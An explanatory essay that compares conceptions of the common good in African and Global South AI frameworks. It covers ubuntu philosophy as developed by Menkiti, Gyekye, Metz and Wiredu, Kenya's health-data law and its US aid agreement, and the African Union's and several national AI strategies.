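# The common good in African and Global South AI ethics frameworks

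## What does it mean for an AI framework to contain an idea of the common good?

The common good is what is good for a community as a whole. Philosophers have long disagreed about whether that is the total of what is good for each member, or something the members can have only together. The same disagreement now appears in documents by governments, international bodies and scholars on what artificial intelligence (AI) should be for. Writers in Africa, Asia and Latin America have produced many of these documents, often with collective goals such as national development in mind. Some African authors draw on ubuntu, a southern African ethical idea often put as "a person is a person through other persons". Developers of AI systems commonly start from the individual instead. They train a system towards the answers that individual people choose or rate more highly, a practice known as preference-based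 alignment.

Health records provide a concrete example. In a 2017 test, CheXNet, an AI system from Stanford University that reads chest X-rays, diagnosed pneumonia more accurately than three of four radiologists. Müller (2022) explains in *Is there a civic duty to support medical AI development* that the system learned from a public database of more than 110,000 images, with matching diagnoses, from 30,805 people. On one view, each record belongs to the patient, who may release or withhold it for any reason. On the rival view, the records together form a shared resource that patients, health workers and taxpayers have all helped to build, and a patient who withholds hers makes it slightly worse for everybody else.

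Kenya's parliament wrote both views into one law. Under section 4 of the *Digital Health Act* (2023), health data is "a strategic national asset", and section 23 makes the health minister responsible for its use for the public good. Under section 31, however, a healthcare provider needs consent to process sensitive data, with exceptions for public health and other legal requirements, and the patient may withdraw that consent at any time. European Union law instead permits the reuse of records for research, policymaking and AI training by default, but lets each person opt out without giving a reason, according to TEHDAS2's *D8.1 Guideline for Health Data Access Bodies on implementing opt-out* (2026), non-binding advice from an EU project that prepares national authorities for the new rules. In Finland, according to *A solidarity paradox*, supporters of reuse present it as a national project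 to which everyone should contribute, as people have in the past. A communal view of data is therefore not unique to Africa, and Kenyan patients have a right to refuse, at least in law.

### Three conceptions of the common good

The aggregate conception defines the common good as the sum of how well each member fares, so a policy serves it when the total rises. The English utilitarian Jeremy Bentham identified a community's interest with "the sum of the interests of the several members who compose it". In *Tradition and Modernity* (1997), the Ghanaian philosopher Kwame Gyekye quotes that line as typical of individualist thought and rejects it. He pairs it with the Canadian philosopher Will Kymlicka's view that the common good of a liberal society results from combining everyone's preferences, counted equally, within the limits of justice. Adding up welfare and adding up satisfied preferences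 can give different answers, since people sometimes prefer what makes them worse off.

Applied to health records, the aggregate conception supports what Müller calls the "low risks, high benefits" argument for a duty to share. Its defenders compare an estimated 0.02% risk of falling victim to a health-data breach in the United States between 2009 and 2016 with a 0.7% risk of injury in traffic in 2009, and conclude that researchers should be free to use at least low-risk datasets without asking. Müller replies that such figures often obscure which people run the risk, and leave out how bad the harm would be for them. Adding up gains and losses has the same problem. If a hundred people each gain one unit and one person loses fifty, the total rises by fifty but doesn't show who lost. Giving extra weight to the worst off, as some theorists do, helps. But the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's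 *The Common Good* doesn't count even weighted totals as a common good, because it regards them as standards independent of any social relationship, whereas a common good consists of what members of a community owe it to one another to care about. Policy writers rarely observe that restriction, so the aggregate conception has to stay on the list.

Gyekye holds the shared-conditions conception, in which the common good is the set of conditions and institutions that everyone needs. He objects that a sum of individual goods would be common only by accident. He defines a common good as one that any human being must have in order to function in a society, and he names peace, freedom, respect, dignity, security and satisfaction. In his view, a government can also be a common good, because people set it up to secure such things for all. The American liberal John Rawls arrived at a similar structure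 from a more individualist starting point. According to the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, he used "the common good" for the social conditions that protect citizens' equal liberties and give them a fair chance at attractive positions, including courts, schools and a transport system that gets people to work.

Gyekye infers that the common good and the good of the individual should not conflict conceptually, because the common good consists of things each individual's good requires. That may be true of the items on his list, but governments still have to decide which come first when they cannot secure them all. In December 2025 Kenya signed a health agreement with the United States that ties aid to medical data, and the High Court suspended it over constitutional concerns. The Court of Appeal lifted the suspension in May 2026. According to allAfrica's *Kenya* (2026), the judges later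 explained that the public interest in continued treatment for HIV, tuberculosis and malaria outweighed the risks of letting the programme run until the appeal. They left the privacy questions open. In November, The Rio Times' *US Envoy Defends Kenya Health Data Deal* (2026) reported that the American envoy was defending the patient data as anonymised while the privacy case continued. Every Kenyan needs both medical care and protection from misuse of their records, and Gyekye's list does not rank them. His principle that community and individual have equal moral standing implies that neither should always prevail, but it does not settle this case.

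On the relational conception, certain relationships are part of the good and not just a means to it. Aristotle thought of fellow citizens as friends of a kind, who wish one another well, know that they do, and share a life on that basis. A thought experiment in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy shows how this idea differs from the other two. It describes a society whose members care only about their private affairs, but where high salaries and mutual surveillance draw competent people into every public post. The courts and legislature work, and welfare may even be high. Philosophers in the common good tradition still find a moral defect there, because nobody cares about their shared institutions or the fellow citizens who depend on them.

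Ubuntu is usually relational in this sense. According to *Responsibility Gap(s) Due to the Introduction of AI in Healthcare*, Ubuntu holds that a person's identity and well-being depend on the well-being of the community and on relationships with others. *The Ubuntu Way* applies this idea to medical research as a duty to promote the participant's welfare and the community's interest together, and to respect the participant as part of a community.

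The three conceptions also differ on what counts as a loss. *Datakolonialisme* (Spillebeen, 2026) reports a claim by the Kenyan activist Nelson Amenya that, once the plans for the American agreement became known, many people refused to share their data with the community workers who collect it in their neighbourhoods. Amenya opposes the deal and gives no figure. If he is right, trust between neighbours and health workers had weakened before any question of anonymisation arose. The relational conception treats that as a loss in itself, while on the other two it matters for its effects, such as poorer data and care.

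In practice, authors mix these conceptions. Gyekye defines the common good by basic needs, but he defines a community by a shared way of life and members' concern for one another. His *African Ethics*, in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, presents African ethics as an ethics of duty, not of rights. A policy writer who cites him could be drawing on any of these ideas.

### Strategies, charters, proposals and alignment targets

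The texts that contain such ideas differ in purpose and legal force. An AI strategy sets out the aims and priorities of a government or regional body, usually without legal force. The African Union published one for the whole continent in 2024. An ethics charter or recommendation states principles for those who build, buy or regulate AI. The member states of UNESCO, the United Nations agency for education, science and culture, adopted such a recommendation in 2021. Scholars also publish proposals for what AI ethics ought to be, which commit only the scholars themselves. Kenya's health data law differs from all of these because courts can enforce it.

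Mixing up different kinds of African AI framework leads to mistakes about what "Africa" thinks. For example, a philosopher's essay on ubuntu is weak evidence of what a ministry of technology intends. In Africa Is Country's *The stories shaping Africa's AI future* (2026), Anye-Nkwenti Nyamnjoh and Scott Timcke find a different central moral figure in each way of talking about AI on the continent. The African Union's strategy centres on the developmental state, charged with delivering growth and inclusion, South Africa's policy on data and cloud computing on the sovereign state, and ubuntu scholarship on the person in community.

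An alignment target is whatever developers train an AI system to act in accordance with, such as instructions, preferences, principles or a conception of the good. Unlike a strategy, which may direct money to a ministry, an alignment target governs how a model behaves, for instance when a user asks whether to put her brother's school fees ahead of her own savings. A government could publish a communal strategy and then buy a model that a foreign company had trained on individual ratings, and the strategy would not change the model's answers. Nyamnjoh and Timcke make a related point about sovereignty when they argue that a state can declare authority over technology without having material control of it, especially where it depends on foreign cloud services and imported models. For a charter to become an alignment target, someone has to turn its principles into training data, instructions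 or tests.

Many of these texts come from the "Global South", a loose political term for most of Africa, Latin America and much of Asia. The term is not strictly geographic, since it includes India, which lies north of the equator, and excludes Australia, which lies south of it. Whether it includes China is disputed, and the main bloc of developing countries at the United Nations is called the "Group of 77 and China". The term refers to a shared position in the world economy and in international rule-making, and does not imply a shared ethics.

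### Four questions for any document

To identify a framework's conception of the common good, it helps to ask who counts as a member of the community, what counts as good, who decides, and what happens when a person's claim conflicts with the community's. A list of values seldom reveals the conception, because "inclusion" and "dignity" are compatible with all of them.

Members of a common good may contribute to it or receive from it, and the same people need not do both. *Health data sovereignty* (Timmermann, Atenas and colleagues, 2026) lists patients, their genetic relatives, health workers, the institutions that store data and the states that provide the infrastructure as parties with a justifiable claim to health data. *A solidarity paradox* notes that advocates of data reuse in Finland present citizens as the beneficiaries, yet the data economy is global and nobody has explained how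 the state would redistribute the wealth it makes from records.

The measures and guarantees proposed in a framework help show what counts as good in it. A target for total benefit suggests the aggregate conception, and a promise of a clinic or an internet connection in every district suggests the shared-conditions one. Duties to consult, reconcile or preserve trust suggest the relational conception, provided they are valued for more than their results.

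The makeup of an institution often shows who decides. Kenya's Digital Health Act gives a new agency custody of all health data in the country. Its board consists of a chair appointed by the president, three senior civil servants or their delegates, the data commissioner, a private-sector member, three nominees of the county governors and the chief executive. No seat is reserved for patients. Timmermann and colleagues warn about this kind of gap in general terms, noting that some heads of state have claimed to speak for the people and ended up equating data sovereignty with government control.

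Communitarians hold that community partly makes persons what they are, but they disagree about how to resolve conflicts between person and community. Radical communitarians rank the community above individual rights, while moderate ones give the two equal standing. In law, this difference shows in the exceptions to individual rights. According to TEHDAS2, an EU state may override a patient's opt-out only if national law provides a mechanism, a public body makes the request, the purpose is on a short list or is important public-interest research, and no other source can supply the data effectively and in time. Kenya allows a much wider exception to consent, for "any other statutory requirements".

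### Budget lines and remedies

Authors can list values without ranking them, but a limited budget forces a ranking, as the American health agreements with Uganda and Kenya show. *Digital Colonialism* (Lerner and Barry-Jester, 2026) reports that Uganda will receive $1.7 billion over five years, less than the United States gave before and falling each year, while the United States gets direct access to nine of Uganda's health data systems for seven years. Spillebeen describes the same pattern in Kenya, with five years of investment and seven years of data access. The access outlasts the money, which is better evidence of what the American side wanted than any statement of partnership. It is weaker evidence of what Ugandans or Kenyans value. The lawyer Frank Ssekamwa told Lerner and Barry-Jester that taking the deal meant exploitation and refusing it meant death, and a government that signs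 on such terms may still care a great deal about privacy. Similarly, an AI strategy may have no budget because the government lacks money, not because it is insincere, though the funded aims are still the ones likely to be carried out.

The remedies in a framework indicate how much weight it gives to people who lose out. Health Action International's *The European Health Data Space* (2024) describes a hypothetical patient, Marco, who opts out of letting others use his health data because his record mentions cocaine dependency. A ministry overrides his choice for a national study of substance dependence, without telling him or giving him a way to contest the decision. The example comes from a group campaigning for stronger rights, but it illustrates how someone can have a right to opt out and no way to enforce it. Li (2026) adds that an opt-out is meaningful only if people know that others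 may use their data. TEHDAS2 explains that opting out is also not retroactive, so projects that already have a permit may keep using the records.

Kenya's Digital Health Act carries heavier penalties than most ethics charters. Anyone who steals health data, loses it or passes sensitive data to an unauthorised party can be fined up to one million shillings, imprisoned for up to fifteen years, or both. However, the patient receives nothing under the section on breaches. Patients have a right to erasure of data that is irrelevant, excessive, unlawfully obtained or no longer authorised for retention, but the national system must keep its data for at least twenty years. The erasure clause does not make clear whether withdrawing consent is enough to end that authorisation.

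## What does ubuntu say about persons and their community?

Kenya's parliament put a patient's right to refuse and a national claim on health data into one statute, but did not explain what a patient owes the people around her. Philosophers of ubuntu begin with that question. *Ubuntu* means roughly "humanness" in the Nguni languages of southern Africa, such as Zulu and Xhosa. Shona speakers in Zimbabwe call it *hunhu*, Sotho speakers *botho* and Swahili speakers *utu*. The Nguni maxim *umuntu ngumuntu ngabantu* translates as "a person is a person through other persons".

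Thaddeus Metz distinguishes two senses of the maxim in "Toward an African Moral Theory" (2007), which he revised for Ukpokolo's collection *Themes, Issues and Problems in African Philosophy* (2017). The descriptive sense is that people depend on a community for their identity, and the prescriptive sense is that they ought to support others and so live up to their humanity. The description can hold without the prescription. For example, a bully got his language, name and habits from the people who raised him, but that fact alone gives him no reason to change.

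The prescriptive sense leads to normative personhood, the idea that one becomes a full person by degrees, through good relations with others. According to Gyekye (2002), in *Person and community in African thought*, the Akan of Ghana say that a cruel or selfish man is not a person, and that a kind and humble one is a real person. They are judging the men's conduct and don't doubt that both are human, but the worry is what else people judged not to be persons might lose. Gade (2013), in *Ubuntu and Restorative Justice*, sorted the views he found among South Africans of African descent. Some counted every human being as a person, while others counted only black people, only those who had been incorporated into personhood, or only those who behaved acceptably. His work maps the range of views but does not show how common each one is. People who accept the same maxim can evidently disagree about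 who the "other persons" are.

### Menkiti and Gyekye on which comes first

The Nigerian philosopher Ifeanyi Menkiti gave the communal view its best-known form in "Person and Community in African Traditional Thought" (1984). He started from the Kenyan scholar John Mbiti's sentence "I am because we are; and since we are, therefore I am", and inferred that the community, rather than a fixed quality such as reason or memory, makes someone a person. In his view, people acquire personhood over a lifetime as they take on obligations, and some never acquire it. As evidence, he cited the use of "it" for babies in many languages, including English, and the African practice of holding elaborate funerals for elders but mourning small children with little ceremony. He wrote briefly that rights, "whatever these may be", are secondary to duties to the group.

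Gyekye disputes this evidence. Akan speakers use the same pronoun for a man, a woman and a dog, so if the pronoun implied that infants were less than persons, it would imply the same of old men. Ga-Dangme, another Ghanaian language group, has one pronoun for everything, including stones. Akan parents restrain their grief for a dead child because they fear that too much of it will make the mother infertile, or drive the child too far away to be reborn. Not every elder gets a grand funeral, because the community also considers what the dead person achieved and gave to others. Gyekye concludes that people who fail to gain social status are still persons.

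In Gyekye's own account, which he calls moderate communitarianism, the community only partly makes the person. Reason, a moral sense and the ability to choose belong to human nature, and the community "discovers and nurtures" them. People can use these capacities to examine a custom and reject it if they find it undignified. Each person also has a dignity that gives rise to rights. Gyekye offers a religious basis for this dignity, the Akan maxim that all persons are children of God, and a secular one, the German philosopher Immanuel Kant's argument from rational freedom.

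Calling this view "moderate" can suggest a more even balance than Gyekye always strikes. He gives the claims of community and individual equal moral standing, but he also expects a communitarian society to put duties before rights, and allows it to override some rights occasionally to protect the community's good. Ani (2026), in *Where Communitarianism Stops and Liberalism Begins*, finds equal standing hard to reconcile with Gyekye's claim that the cultural community is prior to the individual. Ani argues that a theory that weighed the two equally could just as well be called moderate individualism. The philosophers J. O. Famakinwa and Bernard Matolino had already used the priority Gyekye gives the community to argue that his position is no different from Menkiti's. Ani replies that every communitarian gives the community some priority, and that the radical ones are those who stress duties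 and leave rights out.

Ani is right that Gyekye and Menkiti still differ. Gyekye grounds rights in the dignity of each person, so a government that overrides a right must justify itself to someone who has a claim of her own. Menkiti's brief remark doesn't require this justification. But Gyekye gives no test for when the community's good is important enough to override a right, so his principle doesn't settle Kenya's dispute over patient data.

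Matolino reads Menkiti as making a metaphysical claim, that the community constitutes the person. Ikuenobe (2017), in *Matolino's misunderstanding of Menkiti's African moral view of the person and community*, defends Menkiti, arguing that he was describing moral personhood. If so, Menkiti and Gyekye disagree about less, because Gyekye agrees that people earn the title of "person" by how they treat others. According to Ani, Gyekye denies only that age or ceremony can confer the title, and he insists that those who fall short keep their rights. On either reading of Menkiti, the two still disagree about whether rights are secondary.

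### Metz's theory of harmony

Metz set himself a different task. He looked for a single principle of right action that would explain moral judgements common in sub-Saharan Africa, and he chose twelve judgements to test candidates against. He thinks Africans and Westerners share six of them: that it is wrong to kill innocent people for money, to have sex with someone without her consent, to deceive, to steal, to break trust and to discriminate by race. The other six he believes to be more common among Africans. They count it wrong to some degree

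- to make policy over dissent instead of seeking consensus;
- to make retribution a central aim of criminal justice;
- to create wealth mainly by competition;
- to distribute wealth mainly by individual rights and not by need;
- to ignore others and break communal norms;
- to fail to marry and have children.

The qualifier "to some degree" matters because stronger reasons can outweigh any of these. Metz describes them as tendencies and draws his evidence from anthropology and other philosophers. For the duty to engage with others, he cites a study of a convent where, after chores and prayers, the German nuns went on knitting or sewing while the African nuns sat and talked. Each group thought the other morally lacking.

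He then took six principles from the literature on ubuntu and rejected five of them.

| What makes an act right | Metz's main objection |
|---|---|
| It respects human life | Lies and broken promises need not threaten anyone's life |
| It promotes the well-being of others | Secret theft or discrimination would be acceptable if it raised the total |
| It promotes well-being without violating rights (Gyekye's view) | Voting and markets may raise well-being more efficiently than consensus and cooperation do |
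| It develops the agent's own social nature | The basic reason to help you would be that it improves me |
| It supports groups whose survival is under threat | Keeping a promise can be right even when it relieves nobody's poverty |

The sixth comes from Desmond Tutu, the archbishop who led South Africa's Truth and Reconciliation Commission after apartheid. Tutu called social harmony the greatest good. Metz thought this was the most promising of the six but too vague, so he broke harmony down into two relationships.

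Metz distinguishes shared identity from solidarity, which he also calls good-will. I share an identity with a group when I think of myself as part of a "we", the others include me in it, and we coordinate to reach common ends. I show solidarity with you when I wish you well, believe you are worth helping, try to help you for your own sake, and am glad when you benefit and sorry when you are harmed.

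Shared identity and solidarity can each exist without the other. Managers and workers in a firm may say "we" and pursue joint projects without caring much about one another. Metz also imagines two strangers in separate rooms. Each presses a button that brings the other a good meal or some money, but neither knows who is helping him. They show solidarity without shared identity. He considers solidarity more valuable, because the party that imposed apartheid had plenty of shared identity. The best relationship combines them, as a loving family does. An act is therefore right insofar as it promotes shared identity grounded in good-will, and wrong insofar as it fails to do so and encourages division and ill-will.

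### Why this is neither a total nor a ranking

Utilitarians judge an act by the total well-being it produces. Metz holds that friendly relationships usually improve people's lives but are valuable even when they don't. He grants that market competition may benefit everyone in the end, but a trader who sets out to maximise his own profit isn't acting for the sake of others. For Metz, that counts against a highly competitive economy even if it makes people richer.

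The 2007 principle resembles utilitarianism in one respect, since it requires people to produce as much harmony as they can. Suppose a village could end a long feud by blaming an innocent stranger for a theft. If the shared anger united everyone else, the principle might seem to justify this. Metz saw this danger and suggested a ban on using division and ill will as means, even to greater harmony.

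Metz's later work changes his account of what has basic moral value. In an article on ubuntu and South Africa's Bill of Rights, he argues that typical human beings have dignity because of their capacity for community, which is their ability to identify with others and show solidarity with them. He considers a human rights violation an especially serious degradation of that capacity. *A Relational Moral Theory* (2022) develops the idea into a general ethics, in which people must respect those who are capable of such relationships, not merely create more of the relationships. On this view, blaming the stranger is wrong whatever the village gains, because the villagers use someone who could have been a friend as a means to their own reconciliation.

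In the theory, each person has this dignity separately and a group has no comparable worth of its own, so the group does not rank above the individual. Metz allows that members of a bad group may owe one another some loyalty, but he thinks they probably have a much stronger duty to try to dissolve the group.

Oyowe (2013) objected that a theory cannot ground individual freedom and rights if it already treats communal harmony as the most fundamental value. This is a strong objection to the 2007 principle, because a right would then hold only as long as it served harmony. Metz's appeal to capacity answers much of the objection, since a woman who leaves her church and avoids her neighbours can still form relationships and so keeps her dignity. It is less clear that she has a right to be left alone, because her dignity rests on an ability she is choosing not to use. Allais (2022), in *Humanness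 and Harmony*, still questions whether Metz can derive human rights from this one value. Because he uses the word "typical", Metz also has more to explain about people whose disabilities severely limit the capacity.

### Wiredu on consensus

Kwasi Wiredu, a Ghanaian philosopher, drew on the traditional politics of the Akan to explain how people who value harmony can make decisions when they disagree. In many small African communities, people kept talking until everyone in the discussion could accept a compromise. Wiredu adapted this practice for a modern state in what he called a "non-party polity". As Metz describes it, voters would still elect representatives by majority, but once in office the winners would represent the whole public instead of a party or a constituency, and would seek one another's agreement on every statute.

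Wiredu and Metz both favour consensus, but for partly different reasons. Wiredu regarded harmonising interests as the means to human well-being. Metz regards agreement as partly an end in itself, because people who agree on a law already share an aim. He adds, following Wiredu, that a minority will feel less excluded than it does under majority rule. In the terms of the previous section, Metz's conception of the common good is relational, while Wiredu's rests on how well people's lives go.

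Consensus gives a dissenter more power than a majority vote does, because nothing can pass without her agreement. It also makes her the only person blocking what everyone else wants. According to Ani, Matolino thinks that theories of consensus put so much weight on the community's claims that they become as objectionable as radical communitarianism. Consensus also protects only the people who take part in the decision. A council of elders could agree unanimously on widows' inheritance rights without hearing from any widows.

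### An old word and a recent doctrine

Writers began to call ubuntu a philosophy or an ethic only in the second half of the twentieth century, though its defenders often present it as ancient wisdom. Gade searched Google Books for the word and found 31 texts from before 1950, the oldest a Bible translation of 1846. As far as he could tell, these early texts always used it for a human quality, described in terms such as "goodness of nature" and "good moral disposition". Stanlake and Tommie Marie Samkange published what Gade believes to be the first book about ubuntu in 1980, as Zimbabwe came under majority rule. The policies they derived from it included a government of national unity, protection for communal landholding, and the use of people's fear of aggrieved spirits to prevent murder.

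The link between ubuntu and the maxim is even more recent. The earliest text Gade found that connects them dates from 1992 and discusses the humiliation of black passengers in South African taxis. He partly credits the philosopher Augustine Shutte for the link's later popularity. Shutte's *Philosophy for Africa* explored the maxim in 1993 but barely mentioned ubuntu. In a new 1995 foreword to the American edition, he introduced it as a book about ubuntu. In 1999 he met Thabo Mbeki, who was about to become president and who spoke of a "moral vacuum" in the country. With Mbeki's approval, Shutte then started an ubuntu study group called "The Common Good Project".

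Gade compares this history with earlier "narratives of return", in which leaders of newly independent states, such as Julius Nyerere in Tanzania, called on their people to recover values from before colonial rule. The comparison casts doubt on claims of unbroken tradition, but it does not show that ubuntu was invented. A search of printed books cannot recover what people said to one another in Zulu or Xhosa in 1850. In *Ubuntu and the globalisation of Southern African thought and society*, Wim van Binsbergen regards ubuntu philosophy as a modern academic reconstruction of ideas that do guide village and family life in the region, but whose age is hard to establish. Metz also openly offers a reconstruction, but he still needs his twelve judgements to be widespread and long-standing because they are his basis for calling the theory African.

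South Africa's courts adopted ubuntu while philosophers were still working out what it meant. The interim constitution of 1993 ended with a passage on the crimes of apartheid that declared "a need for ubuntu but not for victimization" and promised amnesty for political offences, but did not define ubuntu. A former member of parliament asked people who had taken part in the negotiations how the word got into the text, and none could remember. The drafters of the final constitution of 1996 left it out.

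In *S v Makwanyane* (1995), the Constitutional Court abolished the death penalty. One passage in the judgment describes ubuntu as a concept that "permeates the Constitution generally". Justice Yvonne Mokgoro wrote that the idea of human rights based on inherent dignity was no different from the spirit of ubuntu. The judges therefore used a communal idea to protect the individuals with perhaps the weakest claim to public sympathy. The court kept using the word after it was removed from the constitution. By the start of 2013, Gade had counted 22 Constitutional Court cases that mention ubuntu, 20 of them from 2000 or later. One of these, from 2011, cites his article on the word's history.

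### Village ethics and modern states

In *The end of ubuntu*, Matolino and Kwindingwi (2013) accept that people once lived by such an ethic but argue that its time has passed. In their view, its ideals suit a pre-modern way of life, and political elites now use it to narrow discussion of how people should live. They mention the South African government's slogan for public services, *Batho Pele*, "people first". In *Just the beginning for ubuntu*, Metz (2014) replied that the study of ubuntu and its use in politics were only now properly getting started. In *A response to Metz's reply on the end of ubuntu*, Matolino (2015) still held that people should give up ubuntu both as a way of life and as an ethical theory.

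Metz's theoretical argument is stronger. Shared identity and solidarity do not require a village, and his examples include firms, schools, nursing and charity work. A politician's misuse of an ideal is a reason to distrust the politician rather than the ideal. However, Metz leaves open whether harmony is possible among strangers across the world, and how far people may favour their own family or clan over outsiders. Governments face these questions in every budget, though they seldom arise in a village.

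Matolino and Kwindingwi have a stronger case if the claim is that ubuntu describes how people live now. In a later article, *Ubuntu and Violence*, Matolino points out that violence has been central to public life in the countries that gave ubuntu its name. People can fail to live up to an ethic without refuting it, but a government that calls ubuntu the spirit of the nation is making a factual claim, and crime figures are relevant to that claim.

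### Whose Africa?

Metz limits "African ethics" to values associated with the largely black and Bantu-speaking peoples indigenous to sub-Saharan Africa, and explicitly excludes the Arabs of North Africa and white Afrikaners. His account therefore cannot justify basing a continental AI strategy on ubuntu, since that strategy has to serve Egypt and Morocco as well as Lesotho. Ubuntu also covers varied traditions within sub-Saharan Africa. Gyekye and Wiredu draw mainly on the Akan of Ghana, who live thousands of kilometres from the nearest Nguni speakers, but philosophers count them as contributors to ubuntu because their conclusions are similar.

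Metz can reply that an ethics is no worse for being regional, and that he claims only that certain values recur more often in one part of the world than in others. Allais asks instead in what sense his theory is African at all. *How not to ground an African moral theory* similarly objects that Metz refuses to derive morality from claims about the nature of reality, yet derives people's moral status from properties they possess, and so may be excluding only African metaphysics. Metz deliberately chose a secular theory that doesn't rest on ancestors or God. That makes it easier for outsiders to accept, but some of the people he wants to represent would consider ancestors or God the most important part.

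### Pressure to conform

Critics have long complained of a "dark side" of ubuntu, in which the community restricts its members' freedom. They can cite the list of twelve judgements, in which Metz reports that many Africans see a strong moral reason to marry someone of the opposite sex and have children, and that many communities welcome polygamy because it produces more children. Gyekye writes that an Akan community judges a person's standing partly by marriage and children, and may call someone who fails to meet its standards a "useless person". A gay man or a woman who doesn't want children falls short of such standards without having harmed anyone. The philosopher Anthony Oyowe has also criticised Menkiti's account of personhood as unfairly gendered, a charge Ikuenobe examines in *Communal Social Architecture, Individual Capacities, and Menkiti's Personhood*.

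Both moderate theories can answer this objection. Gyekye holds that members of a community can judge its customs and reject them. Metz says that respect for communal norms carries only some weight and does not forbid nonconformity. His explanation of why families matter is also more liberal than the custom itself. He argues that having children is good because it enlarges and deepens a "we". Two women who raise an adopted child do that as well as anyone, and relatives who force a gay man to marry show him something closer to ill will than to solidarity.

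The reply creates a problem for Metz, because he judges theories of ubuntu by how well they account for all twelve judgements, including the duty to marry and procreate. If harmony supports same-sex families and childless lives equally well, it no longer explains that judgement as many people hold it. Metz could drop the judgement from his list, but he would then be correcting the tradition he set out to reconstruct.

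## What do African AI strategies treat as the good?

Most African governments have written about AI in terms of growth, jobs and services, without first deciding whether Metz or Gyekye is right about ubuntu. The main continental text is the African Union's *Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy*, subtitled "Harnessing AI for Africa's Development and Prosperity". The Union's Executive Council adopted it in Accra in July 2024. It is not binding, but it calls for each member state to write a national strategy in line with it.

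The African Union's Continental Artificial Intelligence Strategy ties AI to Agenda 2063, the Union's long-term plan for an "integrated, prosperous and peaceful Africa". Its mission is to speed up social and economic transformation and promote a "cultural renaissance", to minimise the risks to African people and countries, and to build the capabilities that member states lack. Of its fifteen action areas, four deal mainly with governance, information integrity, ethics or safety. The other eleven concern adoption and capacity, including data centres, training, investment, help for start-ups, and the use of AI in government offices, farms, clinics and schools.

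The drafters mostly express the expected benefits as totals, which fits the aggregate conception of the common good. They estimate that Africa's GDP would rise by $110 billion to $220 billion a year if the continent captured 5% of the worldwide gains that the consultancy McKinsey expects from generative AI. They also cite an estimate of up to $1.5 trillion from the accounting firm PwC, which they equate with 6% of Africa's GDP. The 6% can't be right, because they later put the combined GDP of the continental free trade area, which covers all member states, at about $3.4 trillion, and $1.5 trillion is 44% of that. They concede that evidence on AI's social and economic impact in Africa is lacking.

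Other parts of the strategy fit the shared-conditions conception better. It promises to leave "no one and no place behind" and chooses agriculture, health and education as the top three sectors for AI. Its examples include tools that diagnose crop diseases, screening that catches dyslexia early, and translation that lets people who cannot read use public services. The strategy also treats reliable electricity and broadband as foundations, and a farmer without electricity would get none of these benefits even if the national total grew quickly.

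The relational conception is less prominent. The African Union lists "societal cohesion" among the African values that AI could damage, through misinformation and hate speech. But the word "solidarity" appears only once in the fifteen strategic objectives, where it refers to solidarity among member states.

### "Collective community over individuality"

Ubuntu appears in the tenth action area, which calls for ethical principles for AI. The first is respect for human rights and dignity, within regional and international human rights law. The second is respect for diversity, inclusivity and African culture, and its examples include "values such as Ubuntu, which respects collective community over individuality".

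The second item conflicts with the first if it ranks the community above the individual. Suppose a city wants to put facial-recognition cameras in a district with a lot of crime. The African Union lists policing among the services that AI can improve, and unlawful surveillance among the dangers. Most residents want the cameras, but one man, whom the system has twice mistaken for a suspect, does not. If he has a human right against such treatment, it holds whatever his neighbours prefer, because protecting people from majorities is a large part of what rights are for. Putting the community first would instead let his neighbours' wishes decide whether the cameras are installed.

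The second item also conflicts with itself. The same brackets call for including women, migrants and people with disabilities, who have good reason to fear a rule that puts the community first. People often dispute whether migrants belong to "the community" at all.

On a more charitable reading, the drafters may have meant only that ubuntu disapproves of selfishness, since "individuality" is not the same as "the individual". That would be compatible with strong rights. But an official who has to turn the phrase into rules for a procurement contract could not tell from it which meaning to use.

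Few philosophers of ubuntu would accept the stronger reading, in which the group simply outranks its members. Gyekye rejects it in his moderate communitarianism, as does Metz in his later theory. Menkiti comes closest to it, but he was explaining how people acquire personhood, not how governments should make policy. A critic such as Oyowe, who doubts that harmony can ground rights, could argue that the African Union's wording openly puts the group first.

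The rest of the strategy favours rights. One of its eight guiding principles is that AI in Africa will "always uphold human dignity" and respect all the rights in the African Charter on Human and Peoples' Rights, the continent's main human rights treaty. None of the guiding principles or strategic objectives mentions ubuntu. The word does appear in a table that matches AI to the goals of Agenda 2063, alongside folklore, languages, film, music and theatre as part of Africa's cultural identity. The next column, on what AI should do about each goal, repeats nearly the whole list but omits ubuntu. The strategy seems to treat ubuntu as heritage rather than as a guide to how AI systems should behave.

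### Five national strategies

In *Ethics of AI in Africa*, the legal scholar Kinfe Yilma (2025) provides the fullest check on whether ubuntu has entered African AI policy. He examined national strategies adopted between 2018 and 2024 to see whether they contain an "African" perspective on AI ethics, as many academics hope. He had seen reports of strategies in thirteen African countries, but most were not publicly available, and he found only five that governments had published in English. Algeria and Senegal had published theirs only in French. Ethiopia had reportedly adopted a strategy in July 2024 but had not released it, and Sierra Leone's broader technology policy barely mentioned ethics.

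| Strategy | What it provides on ethics | Links to outside standards | Ubuntu or another local ethic |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mauritius (2018) | A call for a code of ethics, with no author or date | AI policies of Western countries as benchmarks | None |
| Egypt (2019; charter added in 2023) | Five principles, including fairness and accountability | OECD, UNESCO and European Union guidelines | None |
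| Ghana (2022) | Guidance for those who develop and adopt AI | OECD and UNESCO guidelines | None |
| Benin (2023) | Laws to require impact analysis and monitoring | Principles common in international guidelines | An indirect echo |
| Rwanda (2023) | Practical guidelines, still unpublished when Yilma wrote | A plan to influence principles at the African Union, OECD and UNESCO | None |

Yilma treats the 2019 AI recommendation of the OECD, a group of mostly rich countries, as the model of a Western framework. Egypt is the most surprising case by that measure. In the preface to its strategy, the president promises to lead and coordinate African and Arab voices in international forums, in line with shared "needs, aspirations, values and principles". The strategy does not list those values. Egypt's later charter lists human-centredness, accountability, fairness, transparency and explainability,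 and safety and security, all principles that Yilma finds in any Western guideline. The charter's drafters also take pride in Egypt being the first Arab or African country to adhere to the OECD principles.

Rwanda's government wants to bring "Rwandan perspectives and interests" to international bodies. Yilma points out that this phrase could mean almost anything, including economic interests. He finds the omission of ubuntu more puzzling in Rwanda's case than in Egypt's or Mauritius's, because other scholars describe the idea as prominent in Rwandan communities. He guesses that the drafters may have overlooked it, that its influence may have declined, or that it may be too general to use, but he has no interviews or drafting records that could decide between these explanations.

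Yilma identifies Benin as the one exception. Its strategy calls for laws under which developers would design AI with due consideration for people, the planet, prosperity, peace, transparency, justice, accountability, privacy, benevolence and solidarity, among other things. The strategy never mentions ubuntu, but Yilma interprets "people, the planet, peace and solidarity" as reflecting it. He adds that research on languages in Benin has found similar ideas there.

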